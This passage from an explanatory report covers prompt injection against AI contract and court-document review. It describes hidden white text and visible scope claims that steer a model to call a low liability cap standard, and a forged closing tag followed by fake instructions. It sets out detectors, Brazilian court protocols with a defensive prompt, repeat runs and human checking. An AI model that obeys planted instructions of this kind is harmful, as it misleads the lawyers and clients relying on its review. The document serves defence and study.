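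A clean result is informative only if the detector is good. If ten of 10,000 contracts contain planted instructions, a randomly chosen contract has a one in 1,000 chance of containing them before screening. That chance falls to about one in 2,000 if PIGuard raises no alarm, and to about one in 10,000 if the two-stage detector raises no alarm. These odds apply only to the kinds of planted instruction in the benchmark. PIGuard would be no more likely to flag a contract with a scope claim than a clean one.

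### What Brazilian courts ask of their staff

Brazil's courts have done the most to make screening a routine part of office work. In November 2025 TJRO, the state court of Rondônia, recommended warning judges and staff to look for mismatches between a case file and the AI's analysis of it. Three sets of more detailed instructions followed in 2026.

*O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), a technical note from CIJMG, the Minas Gerais judicial intelligence centre, limits staff to narrow requests such as summarising, extracting information and structured searches, because a hidden command is less able to influence a narrow task. It tells them never to ask the tool to weigh evidence or decide the merits, and requires them to read and validate everything the AI writes.

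The note also includes a defensive prompt that tells the model to ignore commands in the case file and to report any it finds, giving the full text, its location, the names of the party and lawyer, and whether the model obeyed. The model must then draft a section imposing the maximum fine and referring the lawyer to the bar and prosecutors. This seems rash because, when planted text is rare, even a fairly accurate detector will raise many false alarms, and this prompt turns each one into a draft accusation against a named person. Elsewhere, the note advises judges to ask the party about hidden text before imposing that kind of fine.

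Staff using PSPIJ, the protocol that the Tribunal de Justiça do Estado do Acre endorsed in July, first paste it in and wait for the model to confirm that it is active. They then supply the documents, ideally as text inside tags that identify each one, and make their request. The model begins its reply with any security warning, and staff must read the warning and check the final draft themselves.

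The protocol grades what the model finds by severity. A command to decide a case in a certain way, or to suppress the other side's arguments, is high severity, and the user must type a set phrase to release the draft. An isolated phrase that could be there by chance is low severity and gets only a warning. By its own account, the protocol will produce false alarms and misses, and may not detect hidden layers in complex PDFs. It advises users to test it locally before relying on it. The tags are also vulnerable, because planted text can include a forged closing tag followed by fake instructions, as one of the inserts in the contract benchmark did.

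Proseg-IA, the national programme that the Conselho Nacional de Justiça endorsed on June 9, assigns most of the work to software and the people who run it. Court technology teams should test the whole process, including text extraction, with petitions that contain hidden text, misleading metadata and text outside the page. The council warns that very short tests can create a false sense of security. When software detects planted text, the suggested certificate for the case file records the document, the type of text, what the system did with it, the time and the model version. Judges and staff should receive training, including on how to recognise a manipulated answer, before they use the tools.

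These are recommendations, and the council wants courts to phase them in, starting with the systems most exposed to outside documents. It worries that if everything were demanded at once, courts would comply only on paper. Some courts had already started. STJ's minutes, *Ata da Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia* (2026), record that by August the court was using its AI machines to look for planted instructions.

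The council's decision also clarifies how the hidden commands were found in the Parauapebas case. In CNJ's *Nota Técnica* (2026), the reporting councillor, Rodrigo Badaró, cites the regional labour court's own announcement that Galileu caught the commands and that the judge still checked the content. The court's announcement is better evidence than the second-hand accounts that credited the software.

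None of the three sets of instructions comes with a measured error rate. The Minas Gerais prompt also has the same weakness as PSPIJ, because it relies on the reviewing model to detect text that may be steering it.

### Flattening a file to images

A firm can flatten each file instead of searching it for planted text. Flattening means converting the pages to images and running OCR to create a new text layer. This removes pure white type, metadata and switched-off layers. A planted clause in black type remains, and so may nearly white type that the OCR can read.

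Flattening also destroys useful material. A Word contract loses its live comments and tracked changes, which a lawyer needs to follow the negotiation and produce a redline. A blind lawyer may lose the headings and image descriptions that a screen reader uses. OCR can also introduce errors, and a misread digit in a liability cap could do as much damage as planted text.

Removing hidden text also removes the evidence that someone planted it. CIJMG suggests filters that strip hidden text and metadata automatically, which is hard to reconcile with the Conselho Nacional de Justiça's advice to preserve such text. For the supply contract, it makes sense to keep the original, give the model a flattened copy and tell the lawyer what the conversion removed. The lawyer can then ask the supplier about the white text. Keeping both versions also allows a comparison of the model's reports on them.

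### Blocking the review or warning the lawyer

Heimann and colleagues recommend that a flag alert a lawyer rather than block the review, so that a person decides. They add that frequent false alarms would weaken this safeguard. Blocking doesn't solve that problem, because in the 10,000-contract example, a tool that refused to review whatever PIGuard flagged would refuse 863 clean contracts and still review about five with planted instructions.

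Instead of blocking the review or only warning the lawyer, the software can remove hidden text from the model's input, finish the review and show the lawyer what it removed. Removing the text does little harm even when the alarm is false, since a watermark or a tiny footer seldom affects the meaning of a contract.

Visible text is different because it belongs to the contract. If a sentence correctly states that the service levels are in a side letter, removing it would give the model a less accurate picture of the deal. The tool should keep the sentence and show it to the lawyer beside any finding it might affect, so the lawyer can ask for the side letter. PSPIJ's confirmation step is a reasonable compromise for blatant commands, as long as the user reads the passage before typing the phrase.

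A supplier who knew that the buyer's tool blocked suspicious files could add an obvious command to a 40-page draft shortly before a deadline, forcing the buyer's lawyer to review the whole draft without AI.

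## Checking the redline, summary or report against the document

Screening misses some planted text, especially scope claims in ordinary type, so a lawyer may receive an altered review with no warning, but can still compare it with the contract. A source check, which compares each statement with the passage it cites, will expose statements that the contract contradicts, but not omissions. The type of output, whether a redline, a summary or a report, determines what else the lawyer can learn.

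### Redlines

Document comparison software marks every difference between two versions of a file. To check an AI redline, the lawyer accepts all its changes in a copy and compares the copy with the supplier's original. This reveals any edit the tool made without tracking it, such as changing a notice period from 60 days to 30 while rewriting the rest of the sentence. The comparison doesn't use a language model, so planted instructions can't influence it.

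But the comparison shows only the edits the tool made, not the ones it should have made. The supply contract's redline leaves the cap unchanged, so the comparison shows no edits on page 31. It would look the same if the cap met the playbook.

Comparing the supplier's latest draft with its previous one can reveal more. If the supplier added the white sentence in the second round, software that works from the text layer will list it as an insertion, whatever its colour. It will also show if the cap fell from twelve months' fees to one. This doesn't work for a first draft, which has no earlier version, and comparing it with the buyer's own template would mark almost every line as different.

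### Summaries

*Prompt Injection* (Jablon, 2026) gives the example of a hidden instruction that makes a model report the wrong dollar value when it summarises a long deal document for a client about to sign. If the summary gives a page number for the value, a reader can catch the error in seconds by checking that page.

Omissions are harder to judge because a summary is supposed to leave things out. A two-page summary of a 40-page contract drops most of the text, and the reader gets no list of what is missing.

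Hospitals use AI to summarise patient records and have some data on how often the summaries omit or invent material. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of such tools, describes a pilot study in which 18 percent of 356 AI-written notes had omissions and 11.5 percent contained invented material. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts that found six omissions and one invention. Six doctors who wrote notes by hand for the same patients left out the same items 58 percent of the time, so many of the AI's omissions were probably reasonable. A lawyer could also accept a summary that omitted the notices clause, but not one that omitted the liability cap.

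A summary of the counterparty's redline is easier to check, because comparison software can produce the full list of changes. If the list has 63 changes and the summary covers 60, the lawyer can look at the other three.

### Reports

A report that lists only problems has the same gap as a summary. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested this kind of open-ended review on 115 scientific papers, each with one deliberately inserted error. The best of several AI reviewing systems mentioned the error in only 27 percent of the papers. Some errors appeared in that system's working notes but not in its final review. A contract tool could likewise record the cap in its notes but leave it out of its report.

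According to Kancelaria Skarbiec, a team at Arizona State University built a set of 7,500 contracts with ten kinds of deliberate flaws and found that AI models often missed the subtle ones.

### A table with a row for every playbook item

The lawyer can make omissions visible by asking for a table with one row for every playbook item, including those the model marks as acceptable, instead of a list of problems. Each row gives the clause number, the exact words and the answer. If the model finds nothing, it must write "not found", which the lawyer then checks against the document.

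Suppose the supply contract's liability cap is in clause 18.2. The playbook includes liability caps, so the table must have a row for them, and the lawyer can catch the problem whatever the model enters in that row.

| Entry in the liability cap row | How the lawyer finds the one-month cap |
|---|---|
| Clause 18.2, one month's fees, below playbook | The entry is correct |
| Clause 18.2, one month's fees, standard | The playbook figure of twelve months is in the same row |
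| Clause 18.2, with words changed to say twelve months | A search for the quoted words fails, and the clause itself says one month |
| A different clause, such as a cap on the buyer's liability | Reading the quoted words shows that they limit the wrong party's liability |
| Not found | Searching for "liability", "aggregate" and "exceed" leads to page 31 |

The second entry is the most likely if the white text works as the supplier intended, but the word "standard" appears in the table next to two figures that contradict it.

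Software can check whether quotations appear in the document. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for court staff that does this. The model first copies out the passages it needs. Ordinary software then searches the case file for them and discards any it can't find. The model gives its answer only after this check, with the remaining quotations highlighted on the page. A quotation from hidden text might pass the search, but a lawyer who opened the page would see a highlight over blank space.

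A "not found" result takes more work to check. A liability cap may limit the supplier's "total responsibility" without using the word "liability". Stray spaces from PDF extraction can also make a search for "liability" miss "liabi lity". A font that displays one character while the file stores another could make both the search and the model miss the clause, even though the page looks normal. For important items, the lawyer should therefore also read the parts of the document where the clause would usually appear, such as the liability and indemnity sections, the definitions and the schedules.

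The table covers only what the playbook covers. To find anything else, such as an exclusivity duty in an annex, the lawyer can list the contract's clause numbers, cross off those the table cites, and read the remaining clauses.

### Why ratings are hard to check

A lawyer can check the answer "one month's fees" against clause 18.2, but no passage could prove a rating of "medium risk" wrong. Competent lawyers might disagree about the rating, so one who would have said "high" may assume that there was a reason for the lower rating.

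*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI system as its output becomes harder to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. A fluent explanation of why the cap is a balanced allocation of risk may therefore make the lawyer more confident in the rating without making it easier to check.

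A firm can replace some ratings with rules. If the playbook defines "high risk" as any liability cap below twelve months' fees, the lawyer only needs to check the number of months. This works only for clauses whose risk can be measured with a number.

Nogacki's advice to read the clauses that a model rates most highly also applies to those it labels standard. A hidden instruction that works tends to get a clause labeled standard, and busy lawyers skip those clauses.

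### Models as citation checkers

A lawyer who is short of time might ask another model to do the source check. Experiments on legal citations in *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) suggest that this works for gross errors but not subtle ones. Verma took real citations from US court opinions and briefs, altered some of them, and asked each model whether the text of the cited case or page supported the statement in the passage. The table shows the share of altered citations that 14 model configurations caught.

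| Alteration | Court opinions | Briefs |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced with an unrelated case | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| Replaced with another case cited in the same document | 74–93% | not tested |
| Right case, wrong page | 37–61% | 52–83% |

Kancelaria Skarbiec describes the citations in the first row as references to nonexistent cases, but the replacement cases were real. A database lookup will find an invented case, so no model is needed.

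However, checking only that a cited rule exists leaves most bad citations undetected. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) classified 5,140 citations by 15 models. In 45.2 percent of them, the legal rule was real but didn't support the claim, and in 1.6 percent it didn't exist. A lookup would therefore have caught about one in 30 of the bad citations. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that commercial research tools also often cited real cases for principles the cases didn't support.

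In one of Verma's examples, a passage quoted a court as saying that statements must be analysed in context, but the page Verma substituted was about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the page explicitly made the point. It invented similar justifications for about two-thirds of the wrong-page errors it missed. Among the missed errors where the passage contained a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page in 92 percent of cases, so a plain text search would have caught those errors.

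Verma also tried a stricter prompt that told the models to look for the quoted words and not to accept a page merely because it was on the same topic. GPT-4.1 then caught 66.2 percent of wrong pages in court opinions, up from 38.4 percent, but its false positive rate on valid citations doubled from 11.2 to 22.7 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 36.5 to 51.5 percent and its false positive rate rose by only one percentage point, but it still missed nearly half the errors.

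These figures may slightly understate the models' ability. Legal analysts who labelled a sample of the citations agreed with Verma's labels only 84 to 88 percent of the time, so some altered citations may still have supported the claim. Newer models may also do better.

In a contract review, the same weakness could lead a checking model to accept clause 18.4, on insurance, as support for a statement about the cap in clause 18.2, because both clauses concern liability. It makes more sense to have software check that the quoted words appear in the contract and a person decide whether they support the answer.

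### How often people catch errors

That person may also miss things. In the experiment closest to a playbook check, Worledge and colleagues had 66 law students review debt-collection cases from a Los Angeles court. The students had to decide whether each file, about 55 pages long, met seven legal requirements. After 80 minutes of training, one group worked alone and the other could see an AI tool's answers and quotations. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each.

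A later version of the paper, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reports that the students with the tool were 6.0 percent more accurate and 25.9 percent faster. Its results for each requirement add up to 67 of 89 defects caught by students working alone and 75 by those with the tool. Students with the tool corrected most of its mistakes, but they accepted some wrong answers on points that students working alone got right. On the hardest requirement, tracing who had owned the debt, each group caught only three of six defects.

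Doctors have done worse in similar experiments. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3 percent on average, compared with 84.9 percent for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the drop on those cases was about twice as large.

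In another 2025 experiment, described in PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to adequately address the errors, and 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts were sent unedited, yet 75 percent of the doctors considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* adds that all but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error.

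Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms along with what they believed were an AI system's ratings. When the suggested rating was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. A senior partner would probably catch more errors than a trainee, but not all of them.

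The law students may have done better because they had to answer each requirement separately and had a quotation to check, whereas the doctors in Biro's study were editing fluent drafts. That would favour the playbook table over a written report. But the tasks differed in many other ways, and none of these experiments compared the two formats directly.

None of them tested planted instructions either. Researchers had inserted the errors, or the AI had made them by itself. Errors caused by planted text in plain view could be harder to catch, because the same text may also sway the lawyer who checks the clause.

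Telling people to be careful helps only sometimes. In a Boston University study reported by Scientific American, researchers warned students that ChatGPT summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths. The students checked its summaries more often, but not its maths, and some blamed the time limit. Lawyers have often been warned about invented citations, yet a public tracker cited in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The tracker includes people without lawyers and doesn't show how many filings were sound, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

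Changing the order of work may help more than a warning. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. The buyer's lawyer could read the liability clause and write down their view of it before opening the report.

### What checking costs

One objection to checking everything is that it takes as long as reviewing the contract by hand. According to a study quoted on the legal website Xira, the net value of AI in legal practice can be assessed only after subtracting the cost of verification.

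In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), legal experts took about three to four minutes to review each AI answer to a legal question. At that rate, checking a table with 30 playbook items would take about an hour and three-quarters. If the supply contract has about 45,000 words, reading it all at 250 words a minute would take three hours. Checking only the table is quicker, but a lawyer who does both would need nearly five hours and might as well review the contract without AI.

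Experiments that include people's own checking show time savings, but the savings vary by task. In the Los Angeles study, the tool saved the most time when checking an answer was faster than finding it. It cut the time for confirming the date of the last payment by 34 percent, because students would otherwise have had to search many pages for it. Tracing who had owned the debt required more reasoning, and the tool cut that time by 18 percent, a difference too small to rule out chance.

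Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) found larger gains in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a randomised trial with law students. AI tools raised productivity by 50 to 130 percent in five of six legal tasks, such as analysing complaints and drafting persuasive letters. But the students weren't checking every statement against a counterparty's document. One of the researchers acknowledges in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* that correcting AI work has often been slower than doing the work directly, particularly for highly skilled lawyers.

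Human reviewers also miss things. The Los Angeles court granted all 92 requests for judgment in a random sample, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. So even a partly checked AI review might catch more than a hurried lawyer working alone.

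The best compromise is probably to spend the most time on the clauses where a mistake would be expensive. For the supply contract, the lawyer might read eight clauses in full, including those on liability, indemnities, price and termination, and check the model's answers against them. This would take about half an hour, at three and a half minutes per clause. Checking the quotations for the other 22 items at 30 seconds each would add 11 minutes, plus some time for searches wherever the model wrote "not found". A routine order for office supplies may need less than this, while a contract that could bankrupt the buyer deserves a full reading. Sampling or using a second model might further shorten the low-stakes checks.

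The lawyer should use the playbook and the value of the deal to choose the eight clauses to read before looking at the model's risk ratings. Otherwise, white text that lowers the rating of the liability cap in clause 18.2 will also take that clause off the reading list.

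## Repeat runs, second models, samples and records

A lawyer can read eight clauses by hand for one supply contract, but a firm with a thousand contracts also needs a way to decide which AI reviews to distrust. It can repeat a review on a cleaned copy of the file or with a different model, and its lawyers can recheck a sample of the reviews. These checks are easier if the firm has kept a record of what went into each review.

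### Reviewing the same contract from two files

For a repeat-run test, the lawyer converts the contract's pages to images and rebuilds the text by OCR. The same tool then reviews the original and the rebuilt copy several times each. Only the original contains the white text on page 31. If the tool labels the liability cap standard in the original but below the playbook figure in the copy, something the conversion removed probably changed the review.

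Murray's PhantomLint compares stored text with visible text. The repeat-run test compares reviews, so it shows whether hidden text had an effect. If the model ignored the white text, the reviews will match even though the text is there.

Several runs are necessary because a model can answer the same request differently each time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, asked three models 500 hard legal questions 20 times each, with the randomness setting at zero. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers to 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o to 43 percent and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4 percent. Those models are old, and the questions came from appeals on which the judges had disagreed. A legal expert compared pairs of conflicting answers and found no unsound analysis, only differences in how the arguments were weighed. Risk ratings probably vary in the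 same way, so the test should work better on facts, such as the number of months in the cap.

Some newer models also vary between runs. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) reports that when identical requests to label legal documents were repeated, Gemini 3.5 Flash changed 16 labels, Luna changed 14 and two small Qwen models changed none. Reordering the items changed 30 labels for Gemini and 30 for Luna. In a smaller comparison on five contracts, Astra changed none of its 85 labels when the requests were repeated or the items reordered. The lawyer should therefore use the same questions, in the same order and grouping, for both files.

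Five runs per file are much more informative than three. Suppose five of ten reviews call the cap standard and the other five call it below playbook. If the choice of file made no difference, the chance that all five "standard" answers would come from the same file is 2 in 252, or 0.8 percent. With three runs per file, the equivalent chance is 10 percent. A less clear split is weak evidence even with five runs. If the tool calls the cap standard in four reviews of one file and one review of the other, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 21 percent of the time. Checking 30 playbook items also makes it more likely that at least one will split by chance, so a split on one item is a reason to read the clause but doesn't prove tampering.

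Planted text may also work only some of the time. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that many attacks that had succeeded in a public competition failed on a second attempt against the same model. If white text worked half the time, it would alter all five reviews of the original only 3 percent of the time. An item that keeps changing between reviews of the original but stays the same in reviews of the copy is therefore also worth checking.

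The conversion can itself introduce differences, because layout, font, colour and resolution can all affect the text that software reads from a page image (*CrackedPDFs*, 2026). A misread digit in clause 18.2 would change the review even without planted text. Once the lawyer has found the words that the conversion removed, they can make a cleaner comparison by deleting only those words from the original's extracted text and running the review again. If the tool then rates the cap as below playbook, OCR errors can't be the reason.

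The test can't expose visible planted text, because black type survives the conversion. A planted claim that both legal teams have settled the cap would appear in both files and could mislead the model equally in each. The reviews would also match if the tool already converts every upload to images, or if the hidden text is an off-white that OCR can read.

### Comparing the full contract with its operative terms

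Nogacki's comparison of a full contract with a stripped version is meant for visible wording. The buyer's lawyer can prepare the stripped copy for internal use without the supplier's cooperation. According to Kancelaria Skarbiec, it should omit recitals, references to authority, statements about the circumstances of the deal and claims that a term is standard. In December 2025 Nogacki thought a large difference between the reviews of the two versions would be diagnostic on its own. He now calls it a signal rather than proof.

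The change is sensible, because an honest contract can produce a difference in several ways. For example, a recital may explain that the buyer accepted a low cap for a large discount, and removing it can reasonably lead to a harsher assessment of the cap. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) separates edits that should change a legal answer from edits that should not, and tests whether models respond only to the first kind. Nogacki's comparison works only if the lawyer removes only legally irrelevant text and the model's answer is unaffected by such removals, and neither is safe to assume. Kancelaria Skarbiec reports that a team at the National University of Singapore found legal models systematically sensitive to irrelevant variations.

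Length also affects accuracy. In another study that Nogacki cites, the model became less accurate when researchers inserted descriptions of beautiful scenery between a legal question and its facts. Removing ten pages of boilerplate could therefore improve the review of the liability cap even if none of the boilerplate was slanted.

A lawyer can reduce these false alarms by removing only the sentence that calls the cap a balanced allocation of risk, instead of stripping the whole contract, and then running both versions several times. As a control, they can remove a neutral sentence of similar length from the same page. If the rating changes only when the flattering sentence is removed, that sentence is the likely cause.

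This method works poorly for claims about scope, such as a statement that the service levels are in a side letter. If the stripped copy keeps the statement, both reviews may rely on it. If the copy omits it and the side letter is real, the lawyer gets a false alarm. Asking the supplier for the side letter is a better check.

Nogacki gives no false alarm rate for the comparison. The comparison is probably most useful for a few borderline clauses that matter to the client, where a false alarm adds only a few minutes of reading.

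### Asking a second model

Suppose the reviewing model and a checking model each miss an altered clause 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both will miss it 4 percent of the time. If their errors correlate at 0.5, the figure is 12 percent. The general formula appears in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*:

chance that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

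Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. If both miss rates are 20 percent and ρ is 0.5, the sum is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 0.12.

Gorbett and colleagues measured the correlation by having 15 open-weights models judge whether fixed claims were true. Using classifiers that read the models' internal activity, they found an average of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found an average of 0.39 among nine models from seven families. Those models judged whether one sentence followed from another, which resembles a source check.

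Two runs of the same model are even less independent. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) describes two identical runs in which GPT-5.4 chose which of 1,131 research records to keep. Of the 316 records that belonged in the review, the first run missed 55 and the second missed 54. If the errors had been independent, both runs would have missed about nine of the same records. They both missed 40, which implies a correlation of about 0.68.

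The table applies these correlations to two checks that each miss 20 percent of altered clauses.

| Correlation | Where the figure comes from | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent errors | 4.0% |
| 0.26 | Models from different families, Gorbett and colleagues | 8.2% |
| 0.36 | Models from the same family, Gorbett and colleagues | 9.8% |
| 0.39 | Average pair among nine models, Kohli | 10.2% |
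| 0.50 | Illustration | 12.0% |
| 0.68 | GPT-5.4 run twice on the same records | 14.9% |
| 1 | Identical errors | 20.0% |

A second model helps, but only about two-thirds as much as if the errors were independent. Choosing one from a different company adds little. In Gorbett and colleagues' main comparison, both models accepted 9.8 percent of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9 percent when they came from different families. With another type of classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse. The second model's accuracy matters more. By the formula, a checker from the same family that misses 10 percent of altered clauses would cut the joint miss rate to 6.3 percent, compared with 8.2 percent for a checker from another family that misses 20 percent.

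However, better models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models and found that the errors of more accurate models were more correlated, even between companies. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third by chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* found that the models that erred on its questions chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average.

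This makes voting a poor use of extra models. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of the Colombian questions correctly, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Kohli calculates that the nine models in the sentence experiment carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, although the dataset deliberately included items on which people disagree.

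Disagreement between models is more useful. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the Colombian questions, so a lawyer who looked into every disagreement could have found nearly all the errors. However, each added model increases the number of disagreements to check. A firm also cannot estimate the benefit of a large panel by comparing models in pairs. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on 330 maths problems and found that all of them failed on 5.2 percent, more than twice the rate predicted from pairwise correlations.

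All these figures concern ordinary errors. Planted text can make two models fail for the same reason, but whether both fail depends heavily on which models they are. Dziemian and colleagues tested successful attacks from the competition on the other models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked between 44 and 81 percent of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Opus 4.5.

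A strong second model can therefore protect a lawyer whose review tool uses a weak one, but a weak second model adds little protection to a strong one. The competition involved AI agents taking harmful actions, not reviewing contracts, and participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another. Its exact percentages may not apply to contract review, but a supplier's text that fools the best available model will probably fool several others.

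For hidden text, it is better to give the second model a different file. If the reviewing model reads the original and the second model reads the rebuilt copy, only the reviewing model can read the white text. This makes the second review independent in a way that changing the vendor doesn't. It doesn't help with a scope claim in black type, because both models read it.

A lawyer can also look for contradictions without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. In a contract review, the lawyer could ask in separate requests whether the cap meets the playbook and whether it falls short. Two yes answers would expose an error. But white text might cause the model to say consistently that the cap meets the playbook, and then there would be no contradiction to find.

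### Sampling a large set of contracts

Rechecking a random sample works well for estimating how often a common error occurs, but it can easily miss a rare one. If 5 of 1,000 contracts contain planted text that altered the review, a random sample of 100 has a 41 percent chance of including at least one of them. Raising that chance to 95 percent requires a sample of about 450.

The lawyer may still miss the problem when the sample includes an altered contract. Law students using an AI tool in the Los Angeles experiment missed about one defect in six. The table shows what happens if the lawyer rechecking the sample catches 80 or 50 percent of the altered reviews in it.

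| Contracts rechecked, out of 1,000 | Sample includes an altered one | Lawyer finds one, at 80% | Lawyer finds one, at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41% | 34% | 23% |
| 450 | 95% | 89% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 100% | More than 99% | 97% |

A clean sample of 100 contracts also can't rule out alterations in the rest. Even if the lawyer misses nothing in the sample, as many as 28 of the 1,000 contracts could still be altered, at the usual 95 percent confidence.

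Sampling by risk works better than random sampling when the firm can guess which contracts are likely to have been altered. Suppose 200 of the contracts are high-value agreements on the counterparty's own paper, and four of the five altered ones are among them. Using all 100 checks on that group raises the chance of including an altered contract from 41 to about 94 percent. If the guess is wrong and the group contains none, the chance is zero. Using 80 checks in the risky group and 20 elsewhere gives about an 88 percent chance when the guess is right and still leaves some chance when it is wrong. Only the random part of the sample can support an estimate for the whole set, unless the firm weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

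Spreading the checks across counterparties also makes sense. A supplier that plants text in its standard form will send the same text with every contract, so carefully checking one contract may uncover the text in all of them. A random sample could include eight contracts from one large supplier and none from a small one.

Lawyers already use sampling to check software in electronic disclosure, the exchange of documents between parties to a lawsuit. The software sorts a large collection into relevant and irrelevant documents, and lawyers read a random sample of the ones it rejected, a procedure called an elusion test. Suppose the software finds 810 relevant documents and rejects 9,000 others. If the lawyers find 5 relevant documents in a sample of 500 rejects, the 9,000 rejects probably contain about 90. The software has then found about 810 of 900 relevant documents, or 90 percent.

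Contract teams could use this idea by sampling the items that the tool marked acceptable or "not found", since the errors in an altered review are hidden there. But they would learn little about planted text from an overall success rate of 90 percent, because ordinary errors are scattered across a collection, while a counterparty chooses where to put its text. A tool could be right about 99 percent of liability caps and still be wrong about every cap in one supplier's contracts.

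### Test files with known planted text

A firm can test its own tool on contracts in which the firm has planted instructions. It should also run the tool on the unaltered originals and on copies with harmless inserts of similar length, as Heimann and colleagues did.

A small test set for the liability cap might contain a clean contract, a copy with a hidden instruction, one with a visible scope claim and one with a harmless extra sentence. The firm should run each several times and record both whether the tool raised a warning and whether its report on the cap changed, because planted text can leave the report unchanged without triggering a warning. The Conselho Nacional de Justiça's *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026) also recommends testing comments, overlapping objects, active links and images designed to cause OCR errors.

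A firm should repeat the tests after any update to the model, the vendor's prompt or the software that extracts text, because new versions can be worse. In the tests by Heimann and colleagues, version 2 of ProtectAI's guard wrongly flagged about 100 times as many of Ivo's contracts as version 1. Vendors may also change a model without telling customers, so running the tests monthly is useful too.

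Passing a small test proves little, because a tool that handles 20 altered files correctly could still have a true failure rate as high as 14 percent. The firm should also replace some files each time it repeats the test, since a detector may learn to recognise familiar phrases without getting better at recognising manipulation.

The test files must stay inside the firm. They should be clearly labelled copies of public contracts or the firm's own templates, stored separately from live matters so that nobody sends one out by mistake. Nogacki firmly advises against hiding a harmless marker in a real draft to learn whether the other side uses AI, since a judge sanctioned Elliott for hidden text that Elliott described as a test.

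### Records of what the model read

If someone questions a review months later, the team can't tell from the report alone whether planted text altered the findings. They need to reconstruct what the model received and what people did with the result.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Original file, its hash and the covering email | What the counterparty sent, and when |
| Extracted text and any page images | Whether the planted text reached the model |
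| Prompt, playbook version and settings | What the lawyer and the vendor asked for |
| Model and software versions | Whether an update explains a difference |
| Complete output, with citations | What the lawyer saw |
| Screening flags and removed text | Whether anyone had a warning |
| Human changes, with names and times | Whether a person corrected the error or introduced it |

A hash is a short code that software calculates from every byte of a file. Changing a single character produces a different hash, so a matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed since the firm recorded the original hash. It doesn't show who planted the hidden text, or that the counterparty's version was the same. For that, the firm needs the email or data-room log showing where the file came from.

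The Conselho Nacional de Justiça's list for courts includes most of the items in the table and adds the identity of the user, the filters that ran and the steps taken to contain the problem. The council wants courts to be able to process a document again under controlled conditions. Law firms will find this harder, because the vendor holds many of the records and may treat its standing instructions as a trade secret. Lee and Wood advise asking vendors whether they log flags. A firm should also ask whether the vendor logs extracted text and model versions, and how long it keeps them.

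A firm needs to save the output even if it has all the other records, because the vendor may have retired the model by the time a dispute begins, and even the same model may answer differently on a second run.

### What to do when planted text turns up

Suppose the buyer's lawyer selects the text on page 31 and sees the white sentence. The lawyer should leave the original untouched, because deleting the sentence would destroy evidence and even opening and re-saving a Word file can change its metadata. The lawyer should also make a working copy, record the hash and export the tool's logs before the vendor deletes them on its normal schedule.

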